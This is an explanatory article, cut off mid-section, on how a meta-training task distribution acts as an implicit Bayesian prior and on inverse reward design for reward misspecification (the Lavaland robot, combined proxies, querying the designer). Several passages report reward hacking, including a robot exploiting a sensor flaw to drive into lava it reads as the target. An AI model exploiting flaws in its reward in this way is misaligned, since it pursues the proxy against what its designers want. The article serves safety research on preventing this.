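# The training task distribution as an implicit prior, and reward inference outside its support

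## How training on many tasks gives a network a prior

Meta-training means training a single neural network on many different problems so that it can adapt to a new one after only a little experience of it. A network trained only to tell cats from dogs can't tell cats from horses, but one trained on many small animal-sorting problems may need only a few labelled pictures of horses to learn to do so. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) use this example in their survey, *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*.

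A task is one problem the network may face, with its own rewards or its own rule for generating data. The training task distribution is the set of tasks that designers train the network on and how often each one appears. In reinforcement learning, an agent chooses actions, and training strengthens whatever earns reward. Tasks there often differ in their reward function, the rule that assigns a number to each action in each situation. In a racing game, it might give 1 for reaching the finish and 0 for everything else. After meta-training, the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, usually stay fixed. The network then adapts only through the data in its input or memory, which is called in-context learning.

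A network that adapts quickly must start from some expectation about which tasks are likely, since a handful of data points rarely settles the matter alone. Bayesian statistics has exact terms for this. The prior is a probability for each possible task before any data arrive. The posterior is the probability for each task once the data are in, and Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(task | data) = P(data | task) × P(task) / P(data)

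The denominator is the sum of the numerator over all the tasks. The support of a prior is everything it gives a probability above zero, or a density above zero for a continuous quantity. A strategy is Bayes-optimal under a prior if no other strategy does better on average over tasks drawn from that prior.

A simple example that can be checked by hand is a lever that pays 1 or nothing on each press. In half of the training episodes the lever pays with probability 0.3, and in the other half it pays with probability 0.7. Each episode lasts 30 presses. The network is not told which lever it has, and before each press it must output the probability of a payment.

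Exact inference is easy here. A payment is 7/3 times as probable from the 0.7 lever as from the 0.3 lever, so each payment multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.7 lever by 7/3, and each miss multiplies them by 3/7. After one payment, the odds are 7 to 3, and the right forecast for the next press is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, the average of the two levers' rates weighted by the posterior. After five payments in a row, the odds are 69 to 1 and the forecast is 0.694. The forecast can never exceed 0.7, because no lever in the prior pays more often than that.

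### Why the lowest training loss is the Bayesian answer

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explained why a network learns to follow Bayes' rule even though nobody programs the rule into it. The training loop they analyse clears the network's memory, picks a task at random, generates data from it, scores the network's forecasts and adjusts the weights to improve the score. The score is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to what then happened, so it penalises confident mistakes heavily.

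Of the training episodes in which the first press paid, 70% come from the 0.7 lever and the rest from the 0.3 lever, so the second press pays in 58% of them. The network's input is the same in all these episodes, a single payment, so it has to output the same forecast q each time. Its average loss is −(0.58 log q + 0.42 log(1 − q)), which is lowest at q = 0.58, the Bayesian forecast. The network did not have to compute a posterior to learn this forecast, because sampling tasks and then data had already produced episodes in the proportions that Bayes' rule prescribes. It only had to fit the resulting frequencies.

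The same holds for every history, meaning every record of payments and misses so far, and the average loss at any given press splits up accordingly:

average loss = sum over histories h of P(h) × (average loss of the network's forecast after h)

Here P(h) is the frequency of the history in training. Each term is smallest when the forecast equals the Bayesian one. The excess above that minimum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two forecasts, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they are equal. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) gives a short proof for networks that read a whole dataset at once and fill in a missing label. Ortega and colleagues extend the scheme to agents that act, using reward instead of forecasting accuracy.

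So the training task distribution acts as a prior, whether or not anyone intended it to. If 90% of the training levers paid at 0.7, the best forecast before the first press would be 0.66 instead of 0.5. Replacing the two levers with a range of levers, with every rate between 0 and 1 equally likely, changes the forecasts more. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) train on coins with this distribution in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, and the exact forecast after t tosses is (heads + 1) / (t + 2). Twenty payments in 20 presses would then give 21/22, or about 0.95, compared with 0.70 under the two-lever prior.

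Beliefs of this kind are usually called an implicit prior, because the network behaves as if it held them before seeing any data, but they aren't written down as a formula. Some designers make the prior explicit. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) treats the implicitness as an omission in earlier work and gives the network extra datasets that convey which prior applies. *BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026) describes the BayesFlow software, which can take a description of the prior, such as its width, as an extra input. However, the network learns to use that input from training examples, so training still determines the range of priors it can handle.

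A user can't always change a trained network's prior by choosing the right input. Genewein and colleagues took networks trained on coins of every bias and looked for a prefix, a short sequence placed before the data, that would make them forecast as if only two coins existed, with biases 0.2 and 0.8. No prefix worked. More evidence tends to narrow a posterior around one bias and hardly ever leaves it split between two distant ones. Changing the network's weights can work in cases where no prefix does.

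All of this describes the best possible output. Whether a real network reaches it depends on the network's size and memory, the optimiser and the amount of training. Ortega and colleagues call the assumption that training finds the minimum a very strong one. The gap between a network's output and the exact Bayesian answer under its own training prior is its amortisation error. Inference is called "amortised" when the network does the work once, in training, and reuses the result. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) and *Universal priors* (2026) both found that the gap can be tiny on small problems drawn from the training distribution.

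The factor P(h) in the sum matters more than the minimum does. If a history is rare, a wrong forecast adds little to the average loss, and if P(h) is zero, the network's output has no effect on the loss. The proof by Müller and colleagues has the same restriction. It shows that the optimum matches the Bayesian forecast for all data to which the prior gives a density above zero, but no Bayesian forecast exists for other data. This leads to three situations that recur in all the cases below.

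### A possible but rare history

If the first 20 presses all pay, the posterior odds in favour of the 0.7 lever are (7/3)^20, about 23 million to one, and the exact forecast for press 21 is 0.7 to seven decimal places. A person would probably suspect that the lever always pays. Exact inference cannot reach that conclusion because the prior contains no such lever. Under this prior, the best explanation is a lucky run on the 0.7 lever.

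Such a run opens about one training episode in 2,500. If a network output 0.9 at this point instead of 0.7, its log loss on press 21 would rise by 0.15 in those episodes. Its average loss per episode, which is roughly 19, would rise by only about 0.00006. Training therefore pushes the network only very weakly to correct this mistake, and other errors that are easier to reduce will dominate training for a long time. For this reason, Ortega and colleagues assume a close match only for the most probable sequences.

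*Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (Mishra, Habermann et al., 2025) shows how badly a network can fail away from the bulk of its training data, using a problem whose exact solution is known. The network has to infer ten unknown numbers, each with a normal prior of mean 0 and variance 1, from one measurement of each with noise of variance 1. If the measurements are all 2, the exact posterior for each number has mean 1 and variance 1/2. Such measurements are possible under the model but lie away from most of the training data. The standard network failed completely on measurements this far out or farther. Its posterior variance collapsed to zero, so it reported near-certainty about unreliable estimates.

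Mishra and colleagues also found a way to correct this failure. By Bayes' rule, P(data | task) × P(task) / P(task | data) equals P(data), so for a given observation it must be the same for every task. They added a penalty for any variation in this ratio across tasks, computed on observations whose true answers are unknown. With the penalty, the network's posterior was almost exact, even several standard deviations away from all the data it had trained on. The method needs the probability of the data under each task, or a good estimate of it, which designers of a large training environment seldom have. The result is still good evidence that the failure came from the training signal at unusual inputs, and that the network could represent the right answer.

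When an agent acts, its own behavior partly determines how rare a history is. If it can walk away from the lever and has learned to leave after four misses, it will hardly ever see eight in a row, even though the 0.3 lever readily produces them. As its policy improves, the agent eventually gets almost no practice on such histories.

### An excluded task with possible data

Suppose the lever now pays every time. No training task has this rule, so the task is out-of-distribution, meaning that the training task distribution does not cover it. Each observation is still possible under the prior, so Bayes' rule still gives definite answers. After 100 payments in 100 presses, the odds for the 0.7 lever exceed 10^36 to one, and the forecast remains 0.7. Although the evidence against both hypotheses accumulates, exact inference only becomes more confident in the less bad of the two.

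This is a general property of Bayesian updating. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) states that for a Bayesian agent the truth must be "always already partially believed before it can become known". When the prior excludes the truth, the posterior normally concentrates on the hypothesis in the support with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) states this result for a finite list of hypotheses, as in the lever example, and *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves a version for much richer models. For the lever that always pays, the divergence is log(1/0.7) = 0.36 from the 0.7 hypothesis and log(1/0.3) = 1.20 from the other, so the posterior concentrates on 0.7. The chosen hypothesis is closest to the truth only in how well it accounts for the data, and it may still be far off in the respect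 that somebody cares about.

If a lever pays half the time, its payout rate is equally far from 0.3 and 0.7, and the posterior never settles on either. The odds depend only on payments minus misses, and for a fair lever that difference wanders up and down without limit. After 100 presses, a split of 55 to 45 is ordinary, yet it gives odds of about 4,800 to one in favour of whichever rate the split supports. Later the odds will swing just as far the other way. At most moments the posterior strongly favours one of the two rates, although both are wrong.

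An obvious remedy is to add a catch-all hypothesis. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* warns that somebody has to decide how probable each observation is under "none of the above", and that this choice can change the posterior substantially. In the lever example, suppose one training episode in a hundred uses a lever whose rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After 20 straight payments, the posterior probability that the lever is of this kind is about 55%, and the forecast rises from 0.70 to 0.84. Adding a few tasks to training can therefore change the result a good deal, provided the designers thought of the right kind of task.

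A task can be absent from the training run without being outside the support. Genewein and colleagues point out that a network trained on coins with biases sampled from the full range encounters only finitely many biases, but the ones it missed are not "substantially" novel. They reserve that term for tasks that require behaviour unlike that of any predictor in the training mixture. They concede that such tasks may be hard to identify for the largest language models, whose training distribution nobody can write down.

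When a trained network replaces exact inference, an excluded task brings a further complication, because it tends to produce histories that were rare in training. The lever that always pays is certain to produce thirty payments in a row, but such a run occurs in only about one training episode in 89,000. Kühmichel and colleagues compare this kind of network with a sampler, an algorithm that computes the posterior afresh for each dataset. A sampler that has converged returns the posterior for the assumed model, however poor the model. A network's output can deviate from that posterior, and may then not correspond to any coherent Bayesian update. The deviation need not be harmful; a network that output 0.95 after 30 payments, for example, would be nearer the truth than exact inference. But nothing in its training would have rewarded that answer, so there would be little reason to expect a similar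 improvement on another task.

### Data that were impossible in training

Finally, suppose that a press pays −5. The two training levers and the catch-all pay only 1 or 0, so the data have probability zero under every hypothesis. The reward structure has changed, meaning the form of the reward function (which features count, and with what sign and range) rather than its particular numbers. Bayes' rule now gives zero divided by zero, so the posterior is undefined. Ortega and colleagues set such cases aside at the start by requiring every hypothesis to specify a probability for the next observation after any possible past. Even with that requirement, the weights on the hypotheses after a −5 would still be undefined.

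The network still outputs a forecast after a −5. If its input is a plain number, the −5 passes through the same multiplications as a 1 would. If its input consists of two symbols, one for a payment and one for a miss, the designers must first decide how to encode the −5. Two networks with identical, perfect training losses could output 0.02 and 0.98 here, depending on the architecture, the coding of the input and chance differences between training runs. Ortega and colleagues note that runs from different random starting points can produce networks whose memories work differently, and that accuracy on combinations of input and memory that never occurred in training depends on how the network generalises. They include sequences longer than any in training, so even an ordinary record of 40 presses would be such a case for this network. The consistency penalty of Mishra and colleagues doesn't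 help with the −5 either, because the numerator is zero for both levers and the ratio is therefore the same whatever posterior the network outputs.

Even where the training prior leaves the answer undefined, a network may give a good one. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports two experiments in which a GPT-2 model, a small transformer of the kind behind language models, learned to continue curves from example points. When the model was trained only on multiples of a single cosine wave, its error grew as the test curves mixed in two other waves. In another set-up, the error was negligible everywhere, including regions to which training had given zero probability. The paper's hypothesis is that the model succeeded there because the test curves were combinations of training curves. If so, networks may handle other new tasks that combine old ones, though it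 is hard to see in what sense a loss of 5 is a combination of payments of 1 and 0.

Impossible inputs can also affect a network more strongly than the same amount of real data. Genewein and colleagues trained networks on coins of every bias, then searched for six input vectors, none of them a code for heads or tails, that would prepare the network for a coin of bias 0.2. No six real tosses could do this, because the exact forecast after six tosses is a multiple of one eighth, which can't be 0.2, and later tosses would still change it. The six artificial vectors gave optimal forecasts over the 50 tosses they were tuned for, with only minor losses up to 200. They had put the network into a state close to certainty about the bias, which by Bayes' rule takes far more than six observations. This shows that a network's apparent confidence after an impossible input need not reflect any evidence,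 though it doesn't show what a stray −5 would do, because an optimiser chose these vectors for their effect.

An agent meant to doubt its own reward needs that doubt most in situations its designers did not foresee. If training included no tasks of that kind, it has not determined whether the agent will hold back or carry on. Exact inference would not supply the missing doubt. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang et al., 2022) observes that a Bayes-optimal agent acts in new situations as if the uncertainty were known. A method such as inverse reward design therefore has to put the doubt into the prior beforehand.

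## Inverse reward design and caution from an explicit prior

Engineers who write a reward function for a robot usually test it in a few environments and stop adjusting it once the robot behaves well there. The resulting proxy reward may differ from the true reward, which represents what the engineers want. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that must reach a target across dirt and grass. Its designer never thinks of lava, so the proxy gives lava an arbitrary value, and a robot that maximises the proxy may drive into it. The paper proposes treating the proxy as evidence about the true reward, interpreted in light of the environment in which the designer tested it.

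Inverse reward design needs no meta-training. People specify the prior and the likelihood, and Bayes' rule gives the posterior, so we can trace exactly why the agent is cautious. A trained network would have to learn the same caution from its training tasks.

### The likelihood of a proxy

The method takes the reward to be a weighted sum of features. In a grid of terrain cells, the features of a route could be the number of cells of each terrain that it crosses, and the weights are then points per cell. A designer is more likely to choose a proxy if the behaviour it produces in the training environment earns a lot of true reward:

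P(proxy | w, M) = exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)

Here w is a candidate for the true weights and M is the training environment. The vector φ holds the average feature counts of the routes that the robot would take in M if it followed the proxy, so w·φ is the true reward of those routes. The number β expresses how reliable the designer is. At zero, every proxy is equally likely, and at high values the designer almost always picks one of the best. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ) over all the proxies that the designer could have chosen, or an integral if there are infinitely many. With ∝ for "proportional to", the posterior is:

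P(w | proxy, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)

Suppose the training map offers two routes to the target, a direct one across three grass cells and a dirt detour that loses one point for the extra time. The designer has two proxies to choose from, one for each route, and picks the one that sends the robot on the detour. The true weight on grass is either 0 or −1 per cell, with equal prior probability. If it is −1, the detour earns −1 and the grass route −3, so with β = 1 the designer picks the detour with probability e^−1 / (e^−1 + e^−3) = 0.88. If it is 0, the grass route earns 0 and the detour still earns −1, so the designer picks the detour with probability 0.27. The posterior probability that grass is bad is therefore 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27) = 0.77. With β = 5 it would be 0.99.

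The chosen route touches no grass, so exp(β w·φ) is the same under both hypotheses. All the information comes from Z(w), through the other proxy the designer could have chosen.

### Approximating the posterior

Computing Z(w) exactly is rarely possible because the set of proxies is usually huge or infinite, and each term requires working out how a robot would behave under that proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One, Sample-Z, draws a limited number of proxies at random, solves the planning problem for each and adds up the terms. It worked better when the sample included the candidate w.

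MaxEnt-Z replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over all possible routes in the training environment. This amounts to pretending that the designer demonstrated the proxy's behaviour β times, then using inverse reinforcement learning to infer the reward from those demonstrations. A more reliable designer has a larger β.

### A pessimistic planner

A posterior alone doesn't make the robot careful. When the reward is linear in the weights, a planner that maximises expected reward behaves as if the posterior's average weights were the true ones, so the spread of the posterior has no effect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore used a pessimistic planner. It draws a set of weight vectors from the posterior, scores each cell by its lowest reward under any of them, and looks for the route with the highest total score.

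Another version picks a single worst weight vector for the whole route. In a preliminary comparison, the cell-by-cell version was substantially more robust, probably because the posterior sample is small. In the cell-by-cell version, one sampled vector with a bad lava weight is enough to make lava cells look dangerous, whereas the whole-route version needs one vector that is bad for every type of terrain.

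Pessimism also requires a reference point. Suppose the lava weight could be −10, 0 or +1, and the lava feature is 1 on lava and 0 elsewhere. The worst-case reward is then −10 on a lava cell and 0 on any other. Subtracting 1 from the feature everywhere makes it 0 on lava and −1 elsewhere. For routes with the same number of steps, this doesn't change which route is best under any given weight. But the worst-case reward is now 0 on lava and −1 elsewhere, so the pessimistic planner heads for the lava.

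To prevent this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured rewards relative to a baseline. They compared three baselines: the starting state, the average features in the training environment, and a term reflecting how much reward the available routes offer overall. The training average worked best, which they attribute to the similarity between their training and test maps.

### The Lavaland experiments

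The test bed was Lavaland, a grid world in which the robot moves in four directions. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The researchers measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell. They compared inverse reward design, with either approximation, to a robot that took the proxy literally.

In the simplest condition, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, including one for lava that was always zero in training. Another condition modelled reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in its reward. Two sensors gave matching readings on every training cell, but in the test, one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. Training did not determine which sensor the reward should depend on, so the pessimistic robot went to the target that both sensors identified. The paper gives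 the lava rates only as bar charts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that their method reliably avoided both problems when the features were simple indicators.

They then replaced the indicators with 50 numbers per cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the cell's terrain. The designer intended rewards of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, the designer fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of the known terrains. The results essentially matched those of the simple conditions, even though the robot had no feature for lava. In another version, the designer trained a classifier to recognise the three known terrains and attached rewards to its labels. All the methods did much worse. The classifier had a good chance of labelling at least one lava cell as the target, which misled the literal robot. Inverse reward design faced a harder inference,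 because it had to explain behaviour planned on those labels with a reward that was linear in the raw numbers.

### Why the robot avoids lava

In the grass example, the robot learned about grass from a route that the designer could have chosen. If the training environment has no lava, no route crosses lava, and the lava count in φ is zero for every possible proxy. The lava weight is therefore multiplied by zero in the numerator and in every term of Z(w), so the likelihood doesn't depend on it. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior on the lava weight equals the prior. This also holds under both approximations. The posterior is still defined, unlike in the previous section's example of the −5 payment, because the evidence here is the proxy, which had nonzero probability.

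The robot's caution about lava therefore comes entirely from the prior and the planner. Suppose a shortcut saves 2 points and crosses one lava cell. If the prior assigns probability 1/3 to each of the lava weights −10, 0 and +1, the mean weight is −3. Crossing is then worth 2 − 3 = −1 on average and 2 − 10 = −8 at worst, so both an average-reward planner and a pessimistic one avoid the lava. If we replace −10 with −1 in the prior, both planners cross, even though the evidence is the same and the inference is exact in both cases. The mean weight is now 0, so crossing is worth +2 on average and +1 at worst.

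| Possible lava weights, a third each | Crossing, on average | Crossing, at worst | Average-reward planner | Pessimistic planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10, 0, +1 | −1 | −8 | avoids | avoids |
| −1, 0, +1 | +2 | +1 | crosses | crosses |
| −5, 0, +1 | +0.67 | −3 | crosses | avoids |
| −10, 0, +10 | +2 | −8 | crosses | avoids |

With weights of −10, 0 and +10, the robot is more uncertain than in any other row, yet the average-reward planner still crosses. That planner stays away only if the mean weight is below −2, however wide the prior is. The pessimistic planner responds to the width, but it can miss rare disasters because it works from a sample. If a weight of −100 has a prior probability of 1%, a sample of ten weights will miss it 90% of the time, and a sample of a hundred will miss it 37% of the time.

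The condition that the weights are independent matters too. Some methods require the squares of all the weights to add up to at most 1. Once the evidence fixes the weight on grass at −0.8, the weight on lava can't be lower than −0.6, so the robot becomes less cautious about lava without receiving any evidence about it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot combining a wide prior with pessimism would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava. If gold was also absent from training and has the same prior as lava, it gets the same posterior. They also warn that the method can't be expected to work unless the prior includes a reasonable approximation to the true reward. For example, if the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of the three would represent what the designer wants. They expect follow-up questions to the designer to be key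 to making better use of the posterior.

### Combining several proxies

A designer can also supply more evidence at the start. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, asked people to write a separate proxy for each training environment instead of a single proxy that works in all of them. They treated the proxies as independent given the true weights, so their likelihoods multiply. Thirty online participants designed rewards for five grid worlds, and another 60 did so for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. Participants adjusted the weights with sliders until the behaviour matched a trajectory they had been shown.

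On average, separate design took 51.4% less time than joint design. It also led to 69.8% less regret (the true reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour) in new environments. Bayesian inference from the joint proxy reduced regret as well, but separate design still did better. Its advantage was clearest when each grid contained three or four of the five terrains. With only two terrains, or all five, the methods performed about the same.

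The list of features was fixed throughout. A terrain missing from every training environment stays exactly as uncertain as before, because none of the likelihoods depends on its weight, so their product doesn't either. Ratner and colleagues also plan with the posterior mean, so their robot would avoid lava only if the prior mean were bad enough.

Multiplying likelihoods becomes risky when the proxies conflict. If Alice says she wants toast but nearly always eats cake, any candidate reward makes either her statement or her behaviour very improbable, and the normalised posterior may be meaningless. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) instead simulates behaviour that follows one proxy part of the time and the other the rest of the time, then finds a reward that would explain the mixture. Repeating this with different proportions gives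 a distribution over rewards. The paper proves that an agent following any reward in this distribution earns at least as much true reward as one following the worse of the two proxies.

That guarantee applies to the environment in which the behaviour was simulated. Krasheninnikov and colleagues stress that, for use in other environments, the distribution must contain the true reward itself, because a reward that produces the same behaviour in training may produce different behaviour elsewhere. The procedure fits a single best reward to each simulated mixture. If none of the simulated routes could meet lava, the fit has no basis for choosing a lava weight, so the distribution is not guaranteed to contain a range of lava weights.

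They also describe a cooking example in which the same two proxies can justify opposite actions. One proxy gives 3 points for cake, the other gives 3 points for toast, and both give 1 point for pasta. Cake and toast need dough, while pasta needs flour that hasn't been made into dough. If at least one proxy leads to the right behaviour, the agent should make dough, which is useful for both cake and toast. But if each weight can be wrong independently, cake and toast might both be worth nothing, and the agent should leave the flour alone until it knows more. The right degree of caution depends on which mistakes the designer might have made, which can't be determined from the proxies alone.

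### Asking the designer

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) replaces the single proxy with a series of questions, each a choice between a few candidate rewards. In the paper's example, Alice dislikes night flights but forgets to penalise them, because her booking agent happened to choose a daytime flight in training. The program asks her to choose between a reward that would select a $6 night flight and one that would select an $8 daytime flight. She chooses the second, which shows that she minds the night flight more than the extra $2. Neither flight was the best one available, so this preference could not have been inferred with the original method, which learns only what is best in training.

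The program picks the question whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most. With simulated designers and 20 features, even small questions chosen at random led to lower regret than the original method after as few as five answers. Mindermann and colleagues also tried a true reward that included products of features. When the inference wrongly assumed a plain weighted sum, it became confident but performed badly, much like the posterior that settled on the 0.7 lever when the lever always paid. They state that their questions cannot reveal the weight of a feature that is absent from training, as lava was, though night flights were available in Alice's training environment.

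*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) also chooses the environments. Its program searches a large collection of simulated traffic situations for the one in which a revised proxy would be most informative, and shows it to the designer. Some of the most useful situations looked easy, such as a nearly empty road on which the current reward led to a crash. In a study with 14 robotics experts, rewards designed this way caused fewer violations, such as collisions or driving off the road, than rewards designed on random or visibly difficult situations.

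The reward in this study had six features. If the designer adds a seventh, the program can recompute the posterior from all the earlier proxies, but someone has to think of that feature first. Similarly, He and Dragan note that if deployment differs drastically from the collection of situations, the robot may still fail in ways nobody anticipated.

*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combines questions with a cautious planner and continues learning during use. The robot collects the environments it encounters into batches, and a simulated person answers questions about every environment in a batch before the robot moves on. On 12-by-12 grids, questions about a single environment brought performance close to the optimum after about 50 answers but never identified the true reward exactly. The batch method identified it after 10 to 30 answers, depending on the size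 and number of the batches. The fastest version asked one question in each of ten environments, so it still needed ten answers.

For planning, Liampas compared the worst case over 10 or 100 sampled weights with a score that subtracts a multiple of the reward's variance from its average. A multiple of 1 gave the best balance between reward and certainty. In the lava example with weights of −1, 0 and +1, the variance is 2/3, so crossing would score 2 − 0.67 = 1.33 and the robot would cross. Liampas also tried a multiple of 100, which would lower the score to about −65. The robot would then accept a guaranteed loss of 60 points to avoid a cell where it could lose at most 1. The paper describes a milder form of this as "blindness to success", in which the agent stays where it is safe and neglects its goal.

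In another experiment, each new batch contained features that had been zero in all earlier batches. The robot reached optimal performance after about 40 answers. While the robot was still very uncertain, the cautious planner roughly halved the variance of its reward. Of these studies, this experiment is probably the closest to lava appearing during use. However, the program's list contained all the features from the start, with a prior on each weight. The result shows that the robot can learn about a listed feature when it first appears, which is much easier than noticing one that nobody listed.

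### Features that the evidence leaves open

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a program that tries to detect which reward weights a person's demonstrations leave undetermined. If someone demonstrates carrying a cup past a laptop without paying attention to the distance from the laptop, any weight on that distance explains the demonstrations equally well, just as any lava weight explains the proxy. The program looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, tells the person which ones it is uncertain about, and asks for new demonstrations. In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, new demonstrations given after these explanations slightly improved the learned reward, while new demonstrations given without them made it slightly worse.

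This test would not pick out lava, because a terrain that no demonstration crosses always has a count of zero, and the program treats low variation as a sign that the person was carefully controlling the feature.

A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), changes the prior directly. It keeps what was learned from the demonstrations about well-taught features, makes the prior flat for neglected ones, and concentrates it near zero for features that a language model classifies as irrelevant. The person then answers questions, each a choice between two trajectories. In simulation, this gave 13.0% more reward than the standard method after five questions, and 30.8% more in the most favourable case. In a study with 12 participants, the new prior improved the result, and so did explanations of what to attend to.

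The flat part of this prior makes the program ask about features it has little information on, as a cautious designer would want. The part near zero discourages such questions. If the language model wrongly classified lava as irrelevant, the robot would have a narrow prior like the one in the second row of the table, and would cross the lava. Merker and colleagues also found that when the program misclassified a well-taught feature as neglected, it discarded useful information and performed worse until enough answers had replaced it.

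Other methods depend less on a complete posterior. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes Preference-Based Reward Repair, which asks people to compare the behaviour of an agent trained on the proxy with that of a reference policy. The method then changes the proxy only at steps where its reward was wrongly high. This can correct mistakes that appear in the compared behaviour, but people cannot compare how the policies handle a hazard that neither encounters.

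None of this helps if the relevant feature is missing from the list. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, point out that even methods that track uncertainty fail in this case, because they assume that one of their hypotheses is correct. For example, if a person pushes a robot arm away to keep it at a distance, and the robot has no feature for that distance, it attributes the push to some other feature and learns the wrong objective. Bobu and colleagues propose a robot that first estimates how well its features explain the push, and learns less from it if they explain it poorly.

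Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, go further and let the person teach the missing feature. The person guides the robot from states where the feature is strongly present to states where it is absent. The robot learns the feature from its raw observations and adds it to the reward. The method needed less data and generalised better than learning a whole new reward from demonstrations. However, a person must first notice that a feature is missing, and with lava that may happen only after the robot has driven into it.

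## Prediction games where the correct Bayesian answer is known

Unlike the programs in the previous section, a meta-trained network must learn both its prior and Bayes' rule from its training tasks. This is easiest to check on problems small enough to solve exactly, such as coin tosses, slot machines, weighted sums and small tables of data. Networks usually come very close to the exact answer on tasks like those in training. On other tasks, they sometimes do much better than exact inference would and sometimes produce nonsense.

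### Coins and slot machines

Mikulik and colleagues chose 14 tasks with known solutions. In ten of them, the network predicts the next draw in a random series from the earlier ones. The draws are coin tosses, symbols from a set of three, or numbers from an exponential or a normal distribution. The other four are two-armed bandits, in which the network repeatedly chooses between two levers with unknown payouts to maximize its total payout. Every episode lasts 20 steps and starts with a new random task.

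Three of the tasks use coins and differ only in how training picks the coin's bias. One draws it uniformly between 0 and 1, another favours strongly biased coins, and the third favours coins that mostly land tails. After heads, tails, heads, the exact probabilities of another head are 0.60, 0.63 and 0.33 respectively. Networks that have learned these priors should give different forecasts for the same three tosses.

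The networks were LSTMs, which carry a memory from one step to the next. For the prediction tasks, the researchers measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the exact forecast and the network's, summed over the 20 steps and averaged over 500 episodes. For the bandit tasks, they compared rewards, because several policies can be equally good. The exact bandit policy uses Gittins indices, which score each lever by its expected reward plus the value of learning more about it. Across ten training runs per task, the networks behaved "virtually indistinguishably" from the exact solutions. The runs differed somewhat early in training, then converged on the same behaviour.

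Matching outputs could come from different computations, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared internal states. Two numbers that track the heads and tails so far are enough to solve a coin task exactly. Each toss updates them, and they determine the forecast. The network also updates a memory at each step and uses it to produce an output, but its memory holds 64 numbers, or 512 in the bandit tasks. One such machine simulates another if a fixed translation turns every state of the second into a state of the first, so that both then move through matching states and give the same outputs.

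The test approximates this definition. The researchers gave both machines the same inputs and reduced the network's memory to the two to four dimensions that the exact solution needs. These dimensions captured 88% to 97% of the variation in the trained networks' memories. The researchers then trained a small separate network to translate the states of one machine into states of the other. On 500 new episodes, they measured how far the translated states were from the real ones, and how much the outputs changed when they replaced a state with its translation.

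Translating the network's memory into the exact solution's numbers made both distances almost negligible. Translating in the other direction sometimes produced noticeably different outputs, likely because the counts don't determine the network's state. Training does not penalise a network for remembering more than it needs, so heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads can leave it in different states even though they produce the same counts.

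The distance between states is weak evidence by itself. In the bandit tasks it was often small even before training, probably because different histories put a large random network's memory in different states. Only the outputs showed that the network had learned to use that information during training.

These tests hardly went beyond the training distribution. They differed from training only in running episodes for 30 steps instead of 20, which the networks handled well, but the tasks still came from the same prior. In the bandit tasks, the trained network also generated the histories used to compare internal states, so the comparison hardly covered histories that its own policy avoids. Mikulik and colleagues say the main obstacle to using their method on more complex agents is covering enough possible experience.

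An agent can also perform well without learning the regularity that its designer built into the tasks. Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines*, used a game on a 7-by-7 board in which the player must uncover all the red tiles and as few blue ones as possible. On some boards, simple rules arranged the red tiles in chains, trees or loops. Other boards had similar statistics, such as how often neighbouring tiles share a colour, but came from a random procedure without those rules. People beat the agents on both kinds of board, but they did better on the rule-based boards than on the others, while agents trained for a million episodes on one kind or the other did better on the boards without rules. The rules were fully present in the training distribution, and the best possible player would have used them, but the agents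 seem to have learned statistical patterns that the rules produce. The prior that a network learns can therefore differ from the one its designer wrote, even on the designer's own tasks.

### Regression with few training tasks or many

Training tasks are usually a sample from a much larger set that the network should handle. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied what happens as this sample grows. Each task is a hidden list of eight weights. An example has eight random inputs and one output, which is the weighted sum of the inputs plus noise with variance 0.25. A transformer reads up to 16 examples and predicts each output from its inputs and the preceding examples. The researchers drew M weight lists from a normal distribution, trained the transformer on only those M tasks, and tested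 it on new lists from the same distribution.

Two exact answers are possible here, depending on the prior. If the prior contains only the M training tasks, the best estimate of the weights is an average of the training lists:

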